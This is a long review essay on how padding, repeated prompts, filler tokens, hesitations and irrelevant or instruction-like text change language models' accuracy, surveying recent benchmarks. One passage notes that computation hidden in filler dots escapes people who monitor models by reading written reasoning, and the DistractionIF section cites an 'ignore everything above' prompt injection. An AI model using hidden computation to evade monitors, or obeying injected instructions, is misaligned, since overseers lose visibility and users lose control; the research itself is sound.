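Dhara and Sheth's design can't isolate the effect of length, as they say it does, because all the padding consists of passages that might plausibly contain an answer, and there is no comparison with neutral text. In HotpotQA, the 256-token window around the answer may also leave out the second fact that the question depends on. The model would then have to supply that fact from memory or from the rest of the prompt, where the added passages contain plenty of wrong material. That could explain both the low starting score and the steep fall.

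The experiment shows that a few hundred tokens can do a lot of damage. It also suggests that the number of tokens poorly predicts the amount of damage.

### Very long prompts and newer models

Recent commercial models appear to tolerate large increases in length. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which prompts with ARC-AGI visual puzzles were padded with other puzzles whose solutions were missing. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs.

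*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests whether models can follow chains of citations between scientific papers. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38 and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. Five kinds of padding, including program code, books and unconnected groups of papers, also made no reliable difference. But every model did worse on harder questions, which had longer chains of citations.

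These tests are too small to show that length has no effect. Tran and Saparov used at most 100 questions per setting, so the standard error of Gemini's 11-point drop is about 7 points. The drop could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be 20 points.

A more serious limitation for noisy turns is that both experiments begin at around 100,000 tokens or more. Neither would detect a loss of accuracy that occurs over the first few hundred or few thousand tokens and then levels off. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing prompts that contain many small tasks with padded versions of the same prompts. Adding noise to each task more than doubled the average length, but success rates stayed broadly similar.

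### From long padding to short turns

By a rough calculation, length is likely to contribute little to the damage in a short conversation. In FLenQA, accuracy fell by 24 points over about 2,750 added tokens, or 0.9 points per hundred tokens if the decline was steady. The 51-word diversion in the factorization example is about 70 tokens, and if the model's reply adds another hundred words, the total is around 200. At that rate, accuracy would fall by less than 2 points, compared with the 7.9 points Singh and colleagues measured from diversions.

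For an "um", the same calculation gives a loss of about one point if the reply is a hundred words long, and almost none if it is short. The measured loss was 2.5 to 3 points, but that figure is uncertain enough that length could account for a good part of it.

The calculation is crude because the FLenQA models are older than those Singh and colleagues tested, and the decline may not be steady. On MMLU, Llama lost 11.5 points with the first 3,750 blank tokens and only another 8.7 by 30,000. GSM8K allows a closer comparison because both experiments used it. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.4 points on it with 3,750 blank tokens, even though that is about three times the length of an entire sharded GSM8K conversation. Mistral lost 20 points with the same number of blank tokens but only 12 with twice as many, so its results are too erratic to conclude much from.

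At very short lengths, content can even decide whether added text helps or hurts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1, while "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8. The two added sentences differ in length by only a few tokens, so length can hardly explain the opposite effects. This is a single example from research on older models without chat training, but it shows why the number of added tokens may predict very little.

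*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) also provides direct evidence that short and long additions affect different questions. It added between 10 and 10,000 tokens of made-up words to exam questions and recorded how the results changed on each one. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.54 and 0.24. If short additions had the same effect as long ones, only weaker, both should lower results on the same questions. Random variation between runs lowers all these correlations, but it would not easily explain why the correlation between 10 and 100 tokens is so much higher than the one between 10 and 10,000.

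Estimating the harm from an "um" by scaling down an experiment with 30,000 tokens of padding is therefore risky. These experiments also leave out the effect of an extra reply, because none of them adds a message that the model has to answer. Length more plausibly explains the damage when a conversation runs to tens of thousands of tokens, particularly for small open models like those Du and Gao tested.

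## When do repetition and filler help instead of hurting?

Repeating a whole prompt often makes a language model more accurate, and putting a row of dots between a question and its answer can do the same. Both gains appear mainly when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The repeated messages and "um"s that Singh and colleagues added to conversations lowered scores by 2.5 to 3 points, but these additions were shorter and came earlier in the task, and the model replied to them.

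### A second copy of the prompt

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the order of a prompt matters. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt gives the options first, beginning with "oxygen and nitrogen in air" and "sodium and chlorine in salt", and then asks which one is a mixture rather than a compound. The model processes "oxygen and nitrogen in air" without access to the question, so it can't tailor that processing to what is being asked. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of that option comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can compute whether air is a mixture when it processes the second copy.

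In a prompt of *L* tokens, token *i* can attend to *i* positions. If the prompt is repeated, the second copy of that token is at position *L* + *i* and can also attend to the entire first copy. The earliest tokens gain the most from this, while the last token gains almost nothing because it could already attend to the whole prompt the first time.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they asked not to reason. They used seven sets of questions and ran three of them in two versions, one with the answer options before the question and one with them after, for a total of 70 comparisons. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of them and significantly worse in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance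 would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the attention explanation predicts. They were largest on tasks that the team designed to show the effect. In one of these, the model reads a list of 50 names before the instruction to give the 25th, so it first processes the names with no sign that it will need to count. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%.

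A longer prompt does not explain these results. When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with full stops, keeping the total length the same, accuracy did not improve.

The benefit of repetition mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. In 28 such comparisons, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, which already gives the model a second copy of those parts.

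### Repeating only the question

Repetition helps much less when it leaves out the material the model needs to reread. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models a passage followed by a question, and repeated only the question, so that it appeared three or five times. They found no significant change on any of three reading datasets. The models could already attend to the whole passage when processing the first copy of the question, so further copies could add little.

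Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. They also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could use the question while processing the passage. Averaged over the five models and three datasets, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.7% when the question came only at the end. On SQuAD the models were already close to perfect, but on HotpotQA they answered only 56% correctly and still gained nothing. Having the question in advance evidently doesn't help with every task, and it may matter more for counting through a list than for finding a phrase in a passage.

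Shaier and colleagues also asked the questions without a passage, so repeating the question meant repeating nearly the whole prompt. With five copies of the question, Llama-3.1-8B gained 6, 2 and 3 points on the three datasets, but the other four models barely changed on average. These questions test recall of facts learned in training, and repeating a question can't supply a fact that the model didn't learn. With 500 questions per setting, however, the experiment could easily miss a true gain of a point or two.

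Even full repetition sometimes does harm. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on three small models in *PARTREP*. Qwen 2.5-3B's average over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, and its GSM8K score rose from 84.2% to 87.3%, but its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Gemma 4-E4B lost 1.1 points on MMLU, while Llama 3.2-3B gained 0.7. They used the complete MMLU test set of about 14,000 questions, so Qwen's loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

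Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the repeated prompt may have become too long for the model to use fully, just as models overlook facts in the middle of long texts. This explanation is not very convincing, because the average prompt in their main experiment grew only from about 236 to 471 tokens. Their own method appends only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, about 15% of the total. It raised Qwen's average to 68.3% and its MMLU score to 63.2%. Appending random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, which is further evidence that the benefit depends on which tokens are repeated.

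The GSM8K gain also shows that repetition can still help when a model writes out its reasoning. The team allowed up to 3,000 tokens of output on those problems, and a model of this size could hardly score above 80% without working through them. Leviathan's mostly neutral results with reasoning come from larger models, which may be better at restating what they need.

### Dots as room for computation

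In research on "filler tokens", the term usually means a series of dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, not conversational filler such as "um". These tokens carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

A language model passes every token through the same fixed series of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine everything it needs by the last token of the prompt. Each filler token after the question, such as a dot, adds another position where the model can attend to the question, compute an intermediate result and make it available to later positions. The model processes these tokens in parallel, so they don't increase the number of sequential steps it can carry out. Written reasoning does, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer and can carry the result of the previous step.

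Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrated this with a puzzle. The model receives a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. One way to solve the puzzle is to add every pair of strings and look for a third that completes the sum. Each pair can be checked independently, so the model can use different dots to check different pairs.

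The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of six entries with three digits each, it could learn the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, which contain 66 pairs, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached only 66%, close to guessing, even though that version trained for five times as many passes through the data.

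Learning to use the dots was difficult, and the successful models also saw examples with the pair sums written out. In a harder version with 14 entries, models that trained only on dots stayed at about 71%. Examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, also failed to teach the skill in nearly every run. Pfau and colleagues therefore doubted that the language models of the time would benefit from filler, and most of the evidence supported this doubt. They cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K in one of those early tests, but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of arithmetic.

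### Larger models and filler

Later models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit experiments on commercial models with overturning the earlier view. In the December 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition math problems immediately, with no written working. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect. Placeholder Latin text worked as well as counting, and changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the gain probably doesn't come from a hint that the model should try harder. Very long filler often lowered accuracy.

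Brauer and colleagues then studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose internal workings are open to inspection. The test questions have hidden intermediate steps. One type asks, for example, for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and another for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. A third type asks for a letter in a name that the model must first recall, such as the capital of an Indian state. The last type is a chain of equations with made-up variable names. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with filler.

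| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter in a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The team tested several lengths of filler and highlighted the ones that worked better, so the smallest gains may be slightly overstated. The gains on equations are not in doubt, because every length produced a significant improvement. But not all large models benefit on every task. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve on addition.

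An average gain can also hide losses. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, counting filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers, or 9%. The net gain was about 3 points, so the filler must also have changed roughly 6% of the answers from right to wrong.

Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the dots using the logit lens, a technique that converts the network's internal state at one layer and position into the words or numbers it most resembles. Across questions like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first fact tended to appear at early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum just before the answer. For tungsten and carbon, the sequence would be 74, 6 and then 80. When the model answered wrongly, the two facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

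The states at the dots also influence the answer. In one experiment, the team took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored states at the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's most likely outputs for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The transfer was partial, but it is strong evidence that the dots hold working results and are not merely a pause.

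A second language model, shown only a list of the words and numbers that stood out at the dots, identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94% of the cases where the final answer was correct. This matters for people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because they can't tell from a row of dots what the model computed. But the questions were chosen to have intermediate results that are easy to name, and the method may work less well for identifying an intention or a plan.

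Leviathan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3, but adding full stops after the question brought no improvement. They used mostly standard benchmarks and told the models that the full stops were irrelevant. Brauer and colleagues used problems with separate hidden steps and began each prompt with five examples that contained filler. Either the tasks or the examples could explain the different results, but neither team varied them one at a time.

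### Meaningless text before the question

Filler before the question shouldn't provide useful computation, because its tokens can't attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from it on their tasks. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, nevertheless report a small benefit from inserting a long row of slashes between the general instructions and the problem.

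Shi and colleagues tested the effect of added tokens on six models, using two sets of competition mathematics problems and averaging five runs. All six models improved on both sets. The average gain was 1.3 points on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and 2.7 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30, so the AIME gain amounts to less than one extra problem. The type, number and position of the added tokens affected the result. If the researchers chose the best combination after seeing the scores, some of the gain could come from that choice.

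In Shi and colleagues' explanation, the slashes don't need to hold any information about the problem. Attention weights sum to one, so every slash takes a little weight from the meaningful tokens. The slashes are identical, and each contributes nearly the same list of numbers. The new attention output is therefore roughly λ × (old output) + *b*, where λ is slightly below one and *b* is a nearly constant shift. In the next part of the first layer, this shift and scaling leave fewer values close to zero and more large ones, which they believe strengthens the signals for digits and mathematical operators.

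They also moved the near-zero values directly, without adding any slashes, and obtained similar improvements. This suggests that the shift can help, but doesn't prove that the slashes help by causing it. The disagreement with Brauer's result remains unresolved. Shi's models are smaller and were asked to solve full competition problems, whereas Brauer's had to give a short answer at once. A gain of one or two points from a long row of slashes is weak evidence that an "um" in the same place would help.

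### Hesitations in spoken questions

Much of the filler in real prompts comes from speech. Transcripts of spoken requests may contain disfluencies such as "um", repeated words, abandoned sentences and self-corrections. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of disfluencies on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, programming, science and common misconceptions.

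In the cleanest comparison, a program inserted about nine fillers into each question and changed nothing else. The questions averaged about 41 words. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, and the loss was similar across the six datasets, from 1.6 to 3.6 points. Each question was a single message, so the drop can't come from an extra reply, as it might in a conversation.

Removing fillers from speech-like text did not restore accuracy. Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions in a conversational style, with about eight fillers each, and accuracy fell by 4.6 points. When a program deleted only the fillers, the loss was 4.8 points, which is not significantly different. The text still consisted of long, run-on sentences with false starts, which seem to have caused most of the loss.

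The team found that the losses from all its changes depended mainly on how many of the question's original tokens remained. Inserting fillers kept about 95% of them but made the question 46% longer in tokens. A rewrite that compressed the question kept only 52% and lowered the score by 15.3 points, far more than the fillers did, although some of those rewrites may also have changed the question's meaning. The team tested small models and warns against assuming losses of the same size in the much stronger models behind commercial voice assistants.

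*Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) found similar evidence in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali by comparing fluent and disfluent versions of the same sentences. Language experts wrote questions about the sentences and rated the answers of two 3-billion-parameter models from 1 to 5. Disfluency lowered the average rating by 0.42 to 0.66 points in all six combinations of model and language. However, the models were weak even with fluent text, never averaging above 2.8.

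The same team found that disfluent input lowered translation scores, but that result is harder to interpret because the score measures how closely a translation matches an expert's version. A model that understood the sentence and faithfully translated a hesitation could score lower because the expert left the hesitation out.

These experiments with natural speech don't isolate fillers, and other disfluencies may do more harm. *Disfl-QA* (2021), an early set of disfluent questions, contains many corrections and restarts. When a speaker asks about one thing and then switches to another, the abandoned question stays in the text and competes with the intended one. The older models BERT and T5 performed poorly on such questions and often treated them as unanswerable. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) found that models that take speech as input handled repeated whole words well but did much worse when the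 speaker repeated sounds within a word.

### Which differences explain the gains and losses?

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Added text | Position | Does the model reply to it? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the prompt (Leviathan and colleagues) | After the whole prompt | No | 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests without reasoning |
| Dots or counting (Brauer and colleagues) | After the question | No | Gains of 3 to 30 points |
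| Long row of slashes (Shi and colleagues) | Before the question | No | Average gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points |
| About nine hesitations (Hu and colleagues) | Inside the question | No | Loss of 2.6 points |
| Repeated message or filler (Singh and colleagues) | Between parts of the task | Yes | Loss of 2.5 to 3 points |

Of the differences between filler that helps and filler that hurts, position has the best evidence. Brauer and colleagues tested filler before and after the question, and only filler after it helped. In the conversations that Singh and colleagues tested, the noise always comes before the last part of the task. When the user says "um" before revealing that snowballs melt, the model can't use the extra token to take the melting into account.

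Repeating a message in the middle of a conversation has the same limitation, because the model still can't see the facts that come later. Sharded conversations also put the question first, and Leviathan and colleagues found smaller gains from repetition in prompts with a similar order.

Helpful filler is also much longer, typically dozens or hundreds of tokens, compared with one or two for an "um". Brauer and colleagues varied the length of the filler and found that accuracy first rose and then levelled off or fell. An "um" adds almost no room for computation, so it does little to offset any distraction it causes.

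None of these experiments compares the same added message with and without a reply. The closest evidence comes from Brauer and colleagues, who asked Kimi K2.5 to write the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts where it complied, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Extra text from the model is therefore not harmful in itself, but a reply to an "um", unlike dots, may contain a premature answer.

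Two experiments varied whether the model could reason. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition lost most of its benefit when the models reasoned step by step. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning on and off, and the loss from hesitations fell from 2.3 to 1.2 points. This is weak evidence, because on 164 problems it means about two lost answers instead of four. The models in Singh's conversations could work through the problem in their replies, so they had less need for extra positions for hidden computation.

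In a noise test that requires an immediate answer, text added after the question may both distract the model and allow more computation before it answers. The score would show only the net effect, so the model could seem unaffected by the noise, or even helped by it, although the added text still caused some errors.

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. The tester would take one set of sharded conversations and insert the same filler either before or after the last real message. The model would reply to the filler in half of the runs, and the tester would run every combination with and without written reasoning. If filler helps by giving the model extra computation, the gain should appear when a long filler comes last, the model hasn't replied to it, and it has to answer without written reasoning.

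## Why does irrelevant content mislead models?

Irrelevant content probably misleads models for more than one reason. A model may apply the usual form of a calculation to numbers that don't belong in it. It may treat a detail as relevant because the user mentioned it, or it may act on anything that looks like a request. Each explanation fits only some of the evidence. The tests also differ in how well they keep the added text from changing the right answer.

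### One extra sentence, then one extra clause

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that most benchmarks gave models only the information they needed. They built GSM-IC by adding irrelevant information to grade-school word problems, and accuracy fell sharply even with the best prompting methods of the time. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information improved accuracy. So did self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts at the same problem.

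The added text in *GSM-NoOp* (short for "no operation"), a set of problems introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), is harder to dismiss because it sounds relevant, though it calls for no calculation. In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

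The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy was 17.5 points lower than on ordinary GSM8K problems for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and 65.7 points lower for the small model Phi-3-mini. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

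Those models are now old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones, but the same type of error still occurs. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna calculated with a wage of 90 cents that the user had explicitly withdrawn.

### Distractors on a graph

People could argue about whether the size of a kiwi matters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed this kind of doubt in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* by generating each problem from a graph. They also wanted to vary the amount of noise, since GSM-IC used only one distractor per problem and short chains of reasoning.

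In their benchmark, GSM-DC, each node of the graph is a quantity, and an arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. A program finds the solution path, which is the chain of quantities needed to reach the answer. It then adds distractors outside the path. Arrows can lead from the path to a distractor but never back, so a distractor can't affect the answer. Templates turn the graph into sentences, and the program shuffles them. One problem, slightly reworded, reads:

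- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus equals its T&T Supermarkets and Meat Markets plus the Science Park's Zion Markets.
- The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets.
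- How many Meat Markets does the Arts Campus have?

The Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. The sentences about the Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The second is more tempting because it mentions all three quantities on the solution path.

Yang and his co-authors scored the written solutions in three ways. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no unnecessary one. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

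On problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The fourteen extra distractor sentences might add about 400 tokens. At the rate of loss in FLenQA, the test of true-or-false questions with padding, that much text would lower accuracy by about 4 points, so length alone is unlikely to explain drops of 24 points.

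Path accuracy is demanding because the scoring program counts it as an error if a solution includes a quantity that the problem mentions but the answer doesn't need. A student who first worked out every quantity and then picked the right one would fail. Answer accuracy held up better than the other two measures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format that the models had learned from examples in the prompt, but the arithmetic may also have let some wrong solutions reach the right number by luck.

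All calculations are modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. The 16 Meat Markets become 1, and a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. The team chose this to keep the numbers small, but it makes their second finding hard to interpret.

Distractors disturb the arithmetic as well as the choice of path. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. On problems of up to 15 steps, its path accuracy was 41.3% and its step accuracy was 35.9%. About 13% of the solutions with a correct path therefore contained a calculation error. When the training problems included distractors, that share was 2%.

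Most failures still came from choosing a wrong path. The model trained on clean problems did so 58.7% of the time, and calculation errors on a correct path added only 5.4 percentage points. The experiment also lacks the same model's path accuracy on clean problems, which would show how often it miscalculates without distractions. In the team's sample error, GPT-4o-mini follows the correct path but calculates 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. The team says irrelevant content did not influence that mistake.

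Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm in longer chains of reasoning. They describe the error rate as proportional to *m*<sup>δ</sup>, where *m* is the number of distractors, and give Grok-3-Beta a δ of 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The value of 0.49 doesn't fit their accuracy figures. It would mean 3.8 times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, which implies a δ of about 0.13. The exponent may come from a different measure of error, but until that is clear, the formula is weaker evidence than the raw scores.

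### Documents, old chats and hard negatives

Word problems test only a narrow range of tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) assembled a broader benchmark, NoisyBench, from eleven existing datasets. It covers reasoning, alignment, the use of software tools and questions about documents. The alignment tasks include BBQ, which tests for social bias.

Each question appears in four versions. The clean version has no noise. The others put one of three kinds of text before the question:

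- random documents from a question-answering collection
- random chat histories from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot
- hard negative distractors

For the document questions, the hard negatives came with the original datasets. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long texts that resembled the question in topic and style but didn't help answer it. Most of the noise is more than 12,000 tokens long, far longer than a digression in a chat.

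A language model then checked each hard negative twice, first for whether it left the question unchanged and then for whether it gave away the answer. This removed 2.7% of the samples and left 2,766. The check may have been less reliable than it sounds, because its instructions describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option. For example, they require the distractor to be a date if the right answer is a date, which makes little sense when the distractor is a document of several thousand words. Lee and colleagues do not report a human check.

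The paper's headline result is a performance drop of "up to 80%". This is the relative loss of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a single very low score can pull it down a long way. The model's score on retail tool tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of 0.8 makes up 72% of the sum. An ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

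The table shows each model's arithmetic mean score without noise, calculated from the published scores, and the points it loses with each kind of noise. The last column shows the published relative loss with hard negatives, which is based on the harmonic mean.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | −6.0 | −12.9 | −23.2 | 38.3% |
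| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | −6.0 | −12.5 | −19.1 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | −11.5 | −10.0 | −18.7 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | −9.8 | −14.4 | −15.5 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | −9.1 | −9.8 | −23.0 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | −13.7 | −11.3 | −22.4 | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | −12.3 | −11.3 | −21.7 | 80.6% |

The models look much more alike when the loss is measured in points. Hard negatives lowered every model's score by between 15 and 24 points, and the small model with the 80% loss lost slightly fewer points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its relative loss is still the largest because it started from a lower score.

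Two results suggest that the content of the noise, not its length, misleads models. Hard negatives hurt every model more than random chats did, although the random chats were the longest kind of noise. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of noise and held the total length constant, the mixtures lowered performance more than any single kind. Accuracy also fell as the noise became more similar to the question. In FLenQA, most models were more accurate when the noise was more similar, but its similar paragraphs had not been written to look useful.

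The effect varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84 to 33 on one set of document questions but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. The mathematics distractors were much shorter, which may have limited the drop, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same problems.

On many tasks, a question counts as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, so the loss on a single attempt could be larger than the reported loss. The tool tasks instead require every attempt to succeed, which is partly why some of their scores are so low.

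In Lee and colleagues' results table, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the bias test by only 4 points and DeepSeek-R1's by only 6. Hard negatives caused much larger drops, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues mistakenly cite these larger drops as evidence that random distractors are enough to cause misalignment.

### Notes to someone else

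Some irrelevant text looks like an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built around comments, reminders and system messages that often remain in copied documents. The user asks for one task, such as a translation or a summary, and supplies a text that contains three of these leftovers.

In one example, the user wants the names, places, times and events from a forwarded email about a server failure. Below the incident report, one colleague asks for lines of at most 15 characters on mobile screens, another reminds the team that Python code must follow a style guide, and a manager wants the key points of a weekly report as a numbered list, but none of them is addressing the model. In another example, the model has to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper, and a note in the middle of the story limits the output to 10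 tokens.

A reply passes only if it meets all five criteria, which cover the task, the format and each of the three leftovers. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked 200 judgements by hand for each of a selection of models.

Larger models often did worse. Without written reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 65.97% of the tests, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. The strict rule magnifies the gap. If the five criteria were independent, these scores would correspond to passing about 92% and 82% of the individual criteria. The small model's score may also overstate its ability to identify irrelevant hints, since a model that fails to detect a hint, or can't carry it out, will also pass.

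Su and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. They took 131 cases in which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed every criterion and compared its bad replies with good ones written by Gemini 3 Pro. The bad replies had 2.24 times the perplexity of the good ones for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. This suggests that larger models are more inclined to follow the leftovers. But the bad replies came from the largest model in the same family, so the ratio may be lower for the bigger Qwen models only because their writing style is closer to that model's.

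DistractionIF is on the border between noise and attack. Its more than 40 kinds of leftover text include a demand to ignore everything above, which the team calls a classic form of prompt injection. Some of the milder cases are debatable because a useful answer can fail. In the email example, a numbered list of the extracted names and places would fail, even though the user never specifies a format and the list would be perfectly useful.

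### A bad smell and a moral choice

Distractors can also change answers that involve no calculation. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short passages and 30 images with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood. They put each passage before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later". A typical unpleasant passage describes a foul-smelling drunk man who grabs "you" by the sleeve at a train station. One neutral passage is about untangling a hairdo after a party.

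In the clearest experiment, the model chose between two actions, one of them plainly wrong, such as ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The table shows the average probability (%) the model assigned to the right action.

| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
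| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues report that distractors shifted moral judgements by over 30%. This is the relative drop for Llama alone, whose score fell 29.7 points, from 96.2 to 66.5. GPT-4.1 lost about one point. More than two thirds of Llama's drop also occurred with neutral passages, so the unpleasant mood accounts for only the last 9 points, and the rest comes from the presence of a passage.

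Images had a similar but weaker effect. The largest drop from the condition without an image was 1.14 points.

The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not first consider whether the passage mattered. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, on a smaller set of 50 scenarios, the drop with unpleasant passages shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2.

### Surface patterns instead of reasoning

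*GSM-Symbolic* gives the best-known version of the view that models imitate solutions without understanding them. This view explains the kiwi error well. In school problems, a number that follows "but" often has to be subtracted, and a model that subtracts the five small kiwis is following that pattern. The view also fits the finding that noise does more harm when it resembles the question.

Lee and colleagues add some evidence from attention. They gave Qwen3-4B simple problems with misleading statistics added. For example, a question about a cat and a dog included a remark that the cat has a 46% probability of weighing 325 grams. The model attended more to the added text when it answered wrongly. This doesn't establish that the attention caused the error, since, as they acknowledge, a model may also attend to a distractor to identify and reject it.

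The GSM-IC results count against a strong version of this view. Self-consistency can help only if the right answer is the most common one among the model's attempts, so on many of the problems that the model got wrong on one attempt, it could find the right answer more often than any other. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information can't give a model a reasoning ability it lacks. It seems more likely that the models could reason about these problems, but unreliably.

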